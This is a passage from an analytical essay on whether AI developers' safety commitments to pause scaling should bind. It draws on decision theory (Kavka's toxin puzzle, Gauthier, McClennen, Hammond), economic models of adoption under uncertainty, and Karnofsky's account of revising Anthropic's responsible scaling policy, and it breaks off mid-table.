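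Staff might respond to the deadline by passing off a poor safeguard as a good one, which the example leaves out. Suppose this happens only under the rule, and that an approved safeguard that doesn't work is worth −3, the same as having none. The rule then loses its advantage once about 46% of approved safeguards don't work. The rule also works only if the people who control the resources dislike the idea of a pause. If managers would welcome one, the rule gives them a reason to miss the deadline.

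A developer that breaks the rule and continues isn't dynamically inconsistent by the definition given earlier, because it always preferred continuing to pausing if the safeguard was late. It adopted the rule to make a late safeguard less likely. Kydland and Prescott still call such plans inconsistent, because the planner will not want to carry them out to the end. A developer can therefore break a sincere promise to pause without any new reason and without changing its mind about what is best when the safeguard is late. People who rely on the promise have as much reason to complain as they would if the developer had changed its mind.

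### The toxin puzzle

In the safeguard example, the developer benefits when staff expect a pause, but the pause itself would only hurt it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a pure hypothetical case of this. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will have the money by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money.

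In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you if you intend tonight to drink a mild toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. You know tonight that by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a killer to shoot you if you refuse. Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since an intention depends on reasons for doing the thing itself. Similarly, a board can't sincerely intend to pause merely because the intention would motivate its staff.

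Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that a rational person would drink. He begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he will lose nothing if he takes his neighbour's help and gives none in return. If he is the kind of person who would do that, and the neighbour can tell, he will have to harvest alone.

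Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of making decisions by how well their lives go if they use it, including the opportunities it brings them. The farmer does better if he can sincerely promise to help, and he can't make a sincere promise while planning to break it. So it is rational for him to keep his word, provided that he still ends up better off than if he had never given it. By the same reasoning, it is rational to drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier adds that you would surely spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube ready to pour the toxin into your mouth, if that would secure the million. Making up your mind to drink would secure it without the bad night.

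Critics reply that becoming someone who would drink may be rational, but that drinking is still irrational. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy denies that an action becomes rational because the intention behind it was rational. Mele (1996) criticises both Gauthier's answer and McClennen's in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, pushes the objection further. Two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. The first plans to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb, so the second makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is his best chance of staying free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire, the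 second should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later changed his view.

Michael Bratman also rejects Gauthier's answer to the toxin puzzle. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) starts from the fact that people organise their lives and work with others by settling on partial plans and filling in the details later. Such plans would be little use if people dropped them at every change of mood. His no-regret condition, mentioned earlier in connection with the self-torturer, is a test of when to stick to a plan. People should stick to a plan to resist temptation, because they will usually regret giving in. But someone who leaves the toxin in the glass will have the money and feel fine, so they have no reason to drink it. A rational person can foresee this, and so can't form the intention to drink.

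Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is being too ready to abandon one's resolutions, which are intentions formed partly to resist later temptation. On his account, a person can rationally keep a resolution by not reconsidering it, even if they would change their mind if they did. This could explain how someone might drink the toxin without reconsidering, but it gives no reason to drink to anyone who does reconsider. *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (Hinchman 2017) criticises both Bratman and Holton, and proposes that people who form an intention expect the story they are living out to lead them to follow through when the time comes.

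The dispute matters more to developers in the safeguard example than in the tree. In the tree, the developer judged in advance that stopping at S was best. If it continues because a launch is near, it will probably regret doing so, and both Bratman and Holton could advise it to stop as planned. In the safeguard example, a developer that continues loses 3 instead of 5, and it need not regret continuing unless staff stop believing its later rules. Gauthier and McClennen can still defend pausing because the policy as a whole does better. If they are wrong, a developer that wants staff to believe this kind of rule will need precommitment or an additional reason to pause.

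### When a pause resembles a failed threat

Even Gauthier doesn't think people should carry out everything they sincerely undertake to do. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it unless the other does his part. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the first farmer with a ruined lane, which is worse for him than if he had said nothing and maintained the lane alone. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a failed one-off threat would be irrational, although he had defended doing so in his earlier work on deterrence.

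The pause rule works much like a threat. The developer uses it to warn staff and managers that a delay will hurt everyone if the safeguard isn't ready, and it works best when the developer never has to pause. If the rule covered only one model and the safeguard was late, pausing would leave the developer worse off than if it had never adopted the rule and the safeguard had been late anyway, so by Gauthier's test the developer should continue scaling.

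Gauthier gives a different answer when a threat belongs to a general policy. A firm that promises to retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money by retaliating on one occasion, but it can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, the developer in the safeguard example can pause for some models and still do better over ten models than it would have without the rule. With the rule, it can expect to have the safeguard ready for eight models and to pause for two, for a total of 70. With discretion, it can expect to have the safeguard ready for four and to continue unprotected with six, for a total of 22.

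However, Gauthier argues that a rational person can't sincerely make what he calls an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would lose more if carried out than the policy had gained. In the example, the rule's advantage over ten models disappears if the loss from each pause is 29 instead of 5. On this view, a developer that expects a pause to put it out of business can't sincerely promise one, no matter how much the promise would help its staff's work.

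Repetition also gives the developer an ordinary reason to pause that does not depend on Gauthier or McClennen. If staff would stop believing the rule after the developer broke it, the next model would be worth 2.2 instead of 7. Pausing now gives up 2 but protects 4.8 on the next model, so the developer should pause if it gives that model at least 42% as much weight as the current one. This reason does not apply to the last model. If staff know which model will be the last, they won't believe the rule for that model, and the developer then has less reason to keep the rule for the model before. A developer that thinks its current model will decide the race with its rivals is in much the same position as the farmer leaving for Florida.

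### Can a company be resolute?

Gauthier's example of price-cutting attributes the policy to "the firm, or its officers" without distinguishing them, but the distinction matters if the officers change. McClennen's case for resolute choice depends on an earlier and a later self cooperating to the benefit of both. He compares them to two players in a game, and in a company they may be different people. A director who joins after the safeguard is already late never adopted the plan, so has no resolution of their own to keep. The director also was not there for the months when the rule made staff work harder, and may own shares that would fall in value if the company paused.

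Staff can't observe the board's intentions directly, so they have to judge by what the company does. If managers promise customers a launch date that leaves no time for a pause, or take engineers off the safeguard to work on the product, staff will conclude that the company doesn't mean to pause. The rule will then have little effect on readiness, even if every director intends to follow it.

The best argument that a company can be resolute comes from McClennen's discussion of rules, which uses a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. Some rules are maxims that sum up what has usually worked, and people may make an exception whenever the reasons behind the maxim favor one. Other rules belong to a practice, such as baseball, and participants give up the right to decide each case from first principles. A new umpire applies the three-strike rule without having helped to write it or promised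 anyone to keep it. An executive who takes charge of safety could likewise treat the pause rule as part of the job, so the company could keep to its plan after everyone who wrote it had left.

Executives follow a safety framework as a practice if, when a model crosses a threshold, they check whether the rule applies and then pause. If they discuss whether a pause would be best on this occasion, they are treating the rule as a maxim, whatever the document calls it. People can change the rules of a practice, but they usually have to follow further rules to do so. Those further rules do little to restrain executives who approve the changes themselves, as they do at OpenAI.

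In a company, resolve and precommitment can be hard to tell apart. Requiring the board to approve any change to a pause rule binds the chief executive from outside, but the company as a whole can still change course. Owners who can replace the board could bind it in turn. More layers make a reversal slower and more visible, but someone at the top must still be willing to enforce the rule when doing so is painful. McClennen makes a related point about laws and penalties, which officials may be reluctant to apply once the threat of them has failed to deter.

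McClennen hopes that organisations will need less enforcement over time. In his account, people first cooperate because of penalties, build a record of keeping the rules, and then gradually drop the penalties as they come to rely on principle. He thinks this can happen where breaches are visible and nobody knows which round will be the last. Both conditions may fail for AI developers, because outsiders may never hear about a waived test and executives may believe that one more model will settle the competition.

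A company has some advantages over an individual. It can write down its reasons for a rule, hire people who agree with the rule, and put someone who doesn't benefit from the launch in charge of applying it. If new employees see themselves as continuing the company's history, Hinchman's idea that a story can help people follow through might also apply to them. The best evidence that a company was resolute would be a costly pause after most of the people who wrote the rule had left, when no outsider could force it to stop and the new leaders would have preferred to go on.

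## The case for deciding afresh at each stage

Defenders of the stage-by-stage rule would rather a developer act on what it knows now than follow a plan from 2023, which reflects what its staff knew then. They accept that developers can be biased when they decide at each stage, but they worry more about promises that people made before they understood the problem.

### Choosing by what lies ahead

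McClennen's resolute chooser gives weight to a plan because they adopted it. The economist Peter Hammond takes the opposite view. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, considers a rule that picks out the acceptable actions at every choice in a decision tree, and requires three things of it:

- The rule must cover every finite tree that anyone could draw.
- At any point in a tree, it must recommend what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
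- If two trees make the same outcomes possible, it must lead to the same outcomes in both, whatever the order of the choices. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

Hammond proved in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) that anyone who follows such a rule behaves as if they ranked all possible gambles from best to worst. Their ranking of two gambles also stays the same if each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. If small changes in probability never cause sudden jumps in what the rule allows, the chooser maximises expected value on some scale, as the developer in the earlier tree did. People who weigh risks in other ways can drop a plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

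McClennen calls the second requirement separability and rejects it, while Hammond thinks it is almost a tautology. When a chooser reaches a later fork, only the rest of the tree is still open to them. An earlier recommendation then "carries no force" unless they count keeping a resolution among the outcomes they care about.

In the safeguard example from the previous section, if the safeguard is late, the developer loses 5 by pausing and 3 by continuing. A developer that follows Hammond's theory continues, unless it values having kept its word at more than 2. In that case it pauses, without overriding any preference. Critics object that anyone can rescue consequentialism by counting more and more things as consequences. Hammond admits this, and would rather argue about which consequences matter. A developer could ask itself whether it would mind having broken a promise that nobody else remembered.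 If it wouldn't, then under Hammond's theory it has no reason to keep such a promise at a loss.

Some theorists dispute how much follows from these principles. According to *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, a chooser can be consistent and consequentialist without maximising expected value, provided we judge consistency by the situations the chooser had in mind rather than by an objective list of possible events. This matters for safety frameworks because "critical in cybersecurity" is a situation someone had in mind, and two models that fit it may have little else in common.

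A company might also lack the complete ranking that Hammond's theorem requires. Hammond's *Rationality in Economics* gives a two-person example that fits a board of directors. One director ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as b, d, a, c, and the other ranks them a, c, b, d. The board rejects an outcome only if both directors prefer another that is still available. At first it rejects d, because both prefer b. It then takes a path that leaves only a and d. The directors disagree about these two, so the board no longer has grounds to reject d and can end up with it, even though both directors preferred b. To avoid this, the board has to remember what it gave up. If it looks only ahead, it can make this mistake even if no director ever changes their mind.

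### Planning around one's later choices

Someone who decides afresh at each stage can still plan. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice on each branch to the present, ruling out whatever they predict they would not choose. They never break a plan, because they only adopt plans they expect to carry out. Hammond describes this as a game between two players with different tastes, the chooser now and the chooser later.

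The developer in the earlier tree would plan to stop at S but would continue on reaching it. Suppose it can also train a smaller model, which has an even chance of being harmless. A harmless small model would be worth only 4. If the small model turns out to be dangerous, no customers will be waiting for it, so the developer would stop and lose 2.

| First step | Value if the developer could trust itself to stop | Value given what it will really do |
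|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 |
| Train the smaller model | 1 | 1 |
| Train the full model | 4 | −5 |

The sophisticated developer trains the smaller model and gets 1. This is better than stopping and much better than the naive developer's outcome, but a resolute developer would get 4. Lotito makes the same point about Hammond's potential addict, who would do best by resolving to take the drug for a while and then stop.

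Defenders of deciding afresh can reply that the 4 is not available to a developer that won't stop. Hammond's own response is to look for a new option, as Ulysses did. In the earlier example, the rope reduced the developer's payoff by 1 but still left it with 3, so a sophisticated developer would use it. Hammond's theory therefore doesn't favour discretion over precommitment in general. Under the theory, developers should ignore plans that nothing enforces, and bind themselves when the benefit outweighs what they give up. To argue against binding, a defender has to show that it gives up a lot, usually because the developer will know more later.

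### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible step can be better than taking it now, even if taking it now is better than never taking it. The gain from being able to decide later with better information is called option value.

Suppose a developer is thinking of publishing a model for anyone to download, which it can't undo. The model has a 70% chance of being harmless, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance of doing harm, which is worth −20. Publishing today has an expected value of 1. If the developer waits a year, it will learn from tests whether the model is harmful. It will then publish only a harmless one, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. But if the developer could withdraw a harmful model and lose only 3, publishing today would be worth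 6.1 and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting is also a mistake if the year's tests reveal nothing.

A binding rule is also hard to undo, so a developer may do better to wait before adopting one. Suppose it could bind itself today to pause at a certain threshold. There is an 80% chance that the threshold is in the right place and pausing there is better than continuing by 5, and a 20% chance that it is in the wrong place and pausing is worse by 5. Compared with always continuing, the rule has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. If the developer instead waits until it knows which case it is in, and pauses only if pausing is better, the expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4.

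The extra 1 is the option value of not having a rule, and the developer gets it only if its later judgement is sound. If bias leads it to pause in only a fraction f of the cases that call for a pause, it gets 4f, which is less than the rule's 3 when f is below 75%. This break-even point is lower when the threshold is less likely to be right. If that likelihood is 60%, the rule is worth only 1, and discretion is better as long as the developer pauses in more than a third of the cases where it should.

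Economists know another difficulty from climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model of a planner who can cut emissions now or wait for better evidence about how much the planet will warm. While the planner waits, carbon dioxide builds up and stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting can be best if evidence arrives fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

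A developer that puts off its rule while it keeps scaling resembles the planner who keeps emitting. Option value gives a developer good reason to delay a rule if the developer also delays the model. The argument is much weaker if the model goes ahead, because the developer can still write a better rule later but can no longer choose not to build the model.

### Economic models of learning about AI harm

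Economists have built several models of how fast to move when nobody yet knows whether a technology is dangerous. The models give different answers, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may at some point cause a disaster. Each sector that is using it when disaster strikes has some chance of being unable to switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it becomes that anything will. A sector should adopt the technology once:

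extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with it)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance of being stuck. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors would be stuck. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

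Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. When the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, the best path in the example takes about 40 years to reach every sector. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years, because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage. In the slightly more cautious published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) say that the path typically accelerates and that faster growth calls for slower adoption if the damage is large. They also find that private firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage.

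Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people often learn about harm only by using a technology. He considers two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is greater than b. With probability μ it is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. If everyone adopts it at once, the harm shows up in the first period and they can stop, so adoption is worth:

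b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

With invented values of b = 2, d = 10, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, people expect to lose 1 in the first period. But the second period is worth 1.26 to them, because they will continue only if the technology has proved harmless. This is more than the expected loss, so they should go ahead.

If they can't reverse the decision, the same numbers give −1.9 for full adoption, and they do best not to adopt at all. If the odds change slightly, so that μ is 0.21, they should start at a little under half of full scale, which is large enough to reveal a good deal and small enough to limit the damage. Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative, in which tests reveal harm without anyone using the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn affects early adoption in his results. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even if they could learn nothing.

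| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Both models are about how widely people use a technology, so they apply more directly to releasing an AI system than to building one. A developer can learn a lot from a system it has trained but not released. Gans points out, though, that lab tests may miss harms that appear only once people change their behaviour. A plan that relies on pre-release tests would miss them too.

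*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a problem closer to AI scaling. In its model, people learn both by advancing the technology, which they can't reverse, and by waiting, which they dislike because they are impatient. Holding back now preserves the option of halting later if the news is bad. The best tool for a regulator is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that changes as evidence comes in. It works regardless of what the firm wants or how it learns, and it is the only such tool that the regulator will still want to use later. The regulator commits to a way of deciding but still uses new information in each decision. The result depends on having a regulator, since a developer that sets its own limit could raise it at will.

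The same paper judges that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 now seems premature, because stronger systems have done no significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point for deciding afresh, but the paper dates from June 2026, two months before OpenAI slowed its scaling over Astra. A few years without disaster are also likely under Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers for a dangerous technology. If the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, there is an 86% chance that it won't happen in the first three.

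A developer that intends to pause at some stage for safety research must choose when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger at any moment as h(F) × e^(−S), where h(F) rises with capability F, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. An early pause protects more of the path ahead. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge from an early pause would go out of date, and only if these gains outweigh the danger the developer accepts in the meantime. If neither condition holds, the developer should do the safety research before scaling further. Nobody knows today how useful future models will be to safety researchers, so a date fixed now could easily be wrong. A developer that wants to delay its pause on these grounds should be able to say what it expects the later research to achieve.

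### Karnofsky on promises made in ignorance

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of flexibility by someone who has had to apply a safety framework. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 and later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, which dropped the implied promise to pause. Speaking for himself, he published his reasons on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the new version. He always saw the original policy as a first version and was frustrated that people treated it as a way to bind Anthropic's future decisions.

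Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise is useful if the people making it foresee the future well enough to promise the right thing, but otherwise makes the right thing harder to do. He gives the example of security, where the old policy pushed Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and in particular to limit how fast data could leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks a company might one day be right to pause on its own, but he has very little confidence that anyone can describe the right circumstances in advance.

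Many people fear that a flexible company will talk itself into whatever suits it. Karnofsky grants that this fear has some merit, and the earlier calculation suggests how much. With a threshold that is 80% likely to be right, a developer should prefer flexibility only if it would pause in at least three-quarters of the cases that call for a pause. A strongly biased developer is badly placed to estimate how often it would pause. If nobody can describe in advance what would justify a pause, outsiders will also struggle to tell afterwards whether the company ignored a case that justified one.

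### The grey zone

Karnofsky once expected a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. He now thinks there is a long "grey zone" in which nobody can argue convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

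Anthropic says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that they are safe, but passing these tests doesn't show that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone to raise the alarm would, in the current political climate, mostly look deluded.

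Anthropic did act in the grey zone, however. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it needed them, because the burden of doing so was reasonable. Uncertainty becomes an argument against acting only when the action is burdensome, and the developer then has to choose whether to continue or stop by default. It will scale through the whole grey zone if it stops only when the risk is shown to be high, and pause throughout if it continues only when the risk is shown to be low. A developer that decides afresh at each stage still has to make this choice, and the pressure to continue will be greatest when a launch is near.

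Rapid scaling also contributes to the grey zone. The biology trial would have been more useful if developers had not released stronger models before it ended. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, this is a reason to scale more slowly. An adaptive speed limit would give researchers time to gather evidence without anyone first having to prove that the risk is high.

### A safeguard almost out of reach

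Karnofsky agrees that promises can act as forcing functions. The RSP's ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Staff in many departments had to cooperate, including people with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something very like the RSP. He calls the result a partial success, although he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

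The next levels had the opposite effect. People understood them to require protection against government-backed attacks, possibly within two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that concludes that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw the urgency disappear. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to a race, where trying to beat your own best time makes you faster than trying to break the world record.

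In the safeguard example, this can turn a good rule into a bad one. The payoffs are the same as before, but the safeguard is now so hard to build that it has only a 10% chance of being ready if staff believe the pause rule and a 5% chance if they don't.

| Policy | Chance the safeguard is ready | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause rule | 0.10 | 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 5 | −3.5 |
| Discretion | 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 3 | −2.35 |

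The rule doubles the chance of success but is still worse, because the developer will almost certainly have to pause. It would need to raise the chance to nearly 18% to break even. The developer might do better with an easier target. Suppose a more modest safeguard is worth 4 and has a 70% chance of being ready under a public goal with no threat of a pause. If it is late, the developer continues and loses 3, so the average value is 1.9. Karnofsky wants goals of this kind, ambitious but achievable.

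The result depends heavily on the loss from continuing without the safeguard. Developers usually demand extreme safeguards because they expect extreme danger, so this loss may be greater than it was for the earlier safeguard. If it is above about 4.2, rather than 3, the pause rule is better even though the safeguard is almost out of reach. But a pause for an unreachable safeguard could last for years and cause a loss far greater than 5. A developer that finds a safeguard impossible has learned that following the rule will cause a large loss, but not that the model is safe without the safeguard, so its original judgment about when to stop might still be right.

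### Pressure on the people who measure

If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old RSP would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky believed this would greatly harm the company and do the public little visible good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he expected the pressure to grow.

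This can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose staff think missing a real crossing would do 100 units of harm. If declaring a crossing does the company 10 units of harm, they should declare one as soon as they think it more than 10% likely. If declaring it triggers a pause that does 60 units of harm, they should wait until they think it more than 60% likely. A heavier penalty leads them to demand stronger evidence, and in borderline cases they may never get it. Under version 3, staff report the level of risk without triggering an automatic pause, so they have less reason to skew the answer.

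Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because he is describing a weakness in his own company's judgement, though he is also defending a change he led. But a developer could relieve the same pressure by having people who wouldn't suffer from a pause do the measuring. He is wary of this for now because outside reviewers would see very sensitive information, Anthropic would have little recourse if they were unreasonable, and hardly anyone has experience of such reviews. Removing the penalty is simpler, but it makes the measurement less useful, because an accurate report that a model is dangerous protects nobody unless someone acts on it.

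### Why revise early?

Karnofsky gives several reasons why Anthropic didn't keep its old promise until a model made the decision unavoidable. The old requirements were already distorting the company's plans and risk assessments every day. The decision might also come soon, and dropping the promise only then would teach others that they can scrap such commitments once keeping them becomes inconvenient. He thinks revising the promise in advance, on principle, sends a better message.

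Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy and relying on its escape clause. Staff would then have had two incompatible sets of priorities, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low. Some people hoped that using the clause would alarm the public and lead to action, but he expected that nobody would be alarmed in the grey zone.

A sophisticated chooser would approve of the timing of Anthropic's admission. If Anthropic could foresee that it would not pause, pausing was never a real option, and admitting this early gave governments and the public time to find other protection. Karnofsky similarly argues that companies won't keep the risk low on their own and that regulators should know this.

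McClennen would object that the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. As long as the promise stood, Anthropic had some chance of keeping it, and staff had a reason to prepare for a pause. A company that revises its promise early because it expects to give in later never finds out whether it would have kept it. Revising early is also easier than breaking a promise during a crisis, because no dangerous model is waiting for release yet and few outsiders are paying attention.

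## The case for commitments that depend on competitors

A developer that won't promise to pause alone might promise to pause if its main rivals do. The fourth camp thinks such promises should bind only if those rivals pause too, because a developer that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

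Some made-up figures show how this could happen. A careful developer has a 60% chance of building a very powerful model before its rival does. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer is first and 20% if the rival is, so the overall risk is 14%. The careful developer could pause to improve its safeguards, which would halve its own risk to 5% but cut its chance of being first to 20%. The overall risk would then rise to 17%.

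The result depends on how dangerous the rival's model would be. With the other figures unchanged, pausing alone raises the total risk only if the rival's model would carry a risk above 12.5%. If both developers' models would carry a 10% risk, pausing alone lowers the total from 10% to 9%. So the argument works for a developer that really is much more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably believe they are.

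### Escape clauses since 2023

In 2023, METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling only if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that the danger was immediate, and keep working with the authorities on limits for every developer, including itself. METR thought developers would still put safeguards first, to avoid having to go ahead openly with dangerous AI.

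The exception in the first RSP, published the same month, was narrower. Anthropic (2023) could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

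Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment offered a much shorter clause, under which a developer might drop its commitments if someone who didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. It mentions neither danger nor an admission, although Karnofsky referred readers to METR for a fuller version. He hoped that nobody would need the clause soon, because a few developers interested in such commitments would probably build the next generation of leading models. But he expected any given capability to get cheaper, which would bring in more developers and make them less likely to all follow the same rules.

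By May 2025, the RSP let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception now covered an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards, an excuse the 2023 footnote had rejected.

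Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone in February 2026, so it no longer needs an exception to that promise. Under version 3.4, if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Outsiders learn more from this than they would have from METR's clause, but Anthropic doesn't have to say that its scaling is unsafe.

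Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he would now tone down METR's language about immediate and unacceptable danger, because developers are unlikely to have clear enough evidence to use it. He still thinks responsible developers shouldn't slow down when others won't. He is also frustrated that people treated the RSP as binding. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. If so, staff were describing a conditional promise as unconditional, and outsiders had good reason to rely on what they heard.

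### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The payoffs for two AI developers might look like this, with the developer's first and the rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

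If the developer and its rival choose independently, both continue and get 1 each. If the developer promises to pause no matter what, the rival continues and gets 5, and the developer gets nothing. But suppose the developer promises to pause if and only if the rival does, and the rival can verify this. The rival now gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it pauses, and both get 3.

Verification matters because the developer will be tempted to cheat. Once the rival has paused, the developer can get 5 by continuing, which puts it in the position of Gauthier's farmer after his neighbour has helped with the harvest. If the rival thinks there is a chance p that the developer will keep its word, pausing is worth 3p and continuing is worth 1, so the rival will pause only if p is above one third. If the rival's payoff from being left behind is −10 rather than 0, p has to be above about 85%. So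 the more decisive developers think the lead is, the better the verification has to be.

The same promise fails, even with perfect verification, if the rival is trailing and prefers both continuing, which it values at 2, to both pausing, which it values at 1. It might think that a joint pause would lock it into second place, or that people exaggerate the danger. The offer then leaves the developer no better or worse off, since it would have kept scaling anyway.

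Karnofsky believes that today's race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone doesn't prove his point, since a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take the opportunity, and get 5 instead of 3. The two games differ in how the rival would respond to a joint pause that it could verify. More relevantly, Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem at all, and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down along with Anthropic. He doesn't name the companies he has in mind, and he accepts that things could change.

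A trailing developer could refute Karnofsky by accepting a verified joint pause. Making real sacrifices to bring one about would also be good evidence against him, for example if the developer let inspectors monitor its training runs or lobbied for a law that would hold it back too. A public statement in favour of a joint pause would be weaker evidence, because a developer gives up little by making one. If a trailing developer turned down a well-verified offer, Karnofsky would look right. But if rivals rushed ahead while one developer paused, that would fit both games.

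Karnofsky also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a joint pause. A developer that pauses first and falls behind may therefore make a joint pause less likely. But a trailing rival has the most reason to refuse the leader's offer if a pause would keep all developers in their current positions.

One way round this is to start the pause at a capability threshold instead of on a fixed date, so that the trailing rival can keep scaling until it reaches the same level. If this raises the value the rival places on a joint pause from 1 to 2.5, the conditional promise works again. A law that penalised developers for continuing could have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit.

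### When Anthropic's policy requires a delay

Appendix A of the current RSP sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
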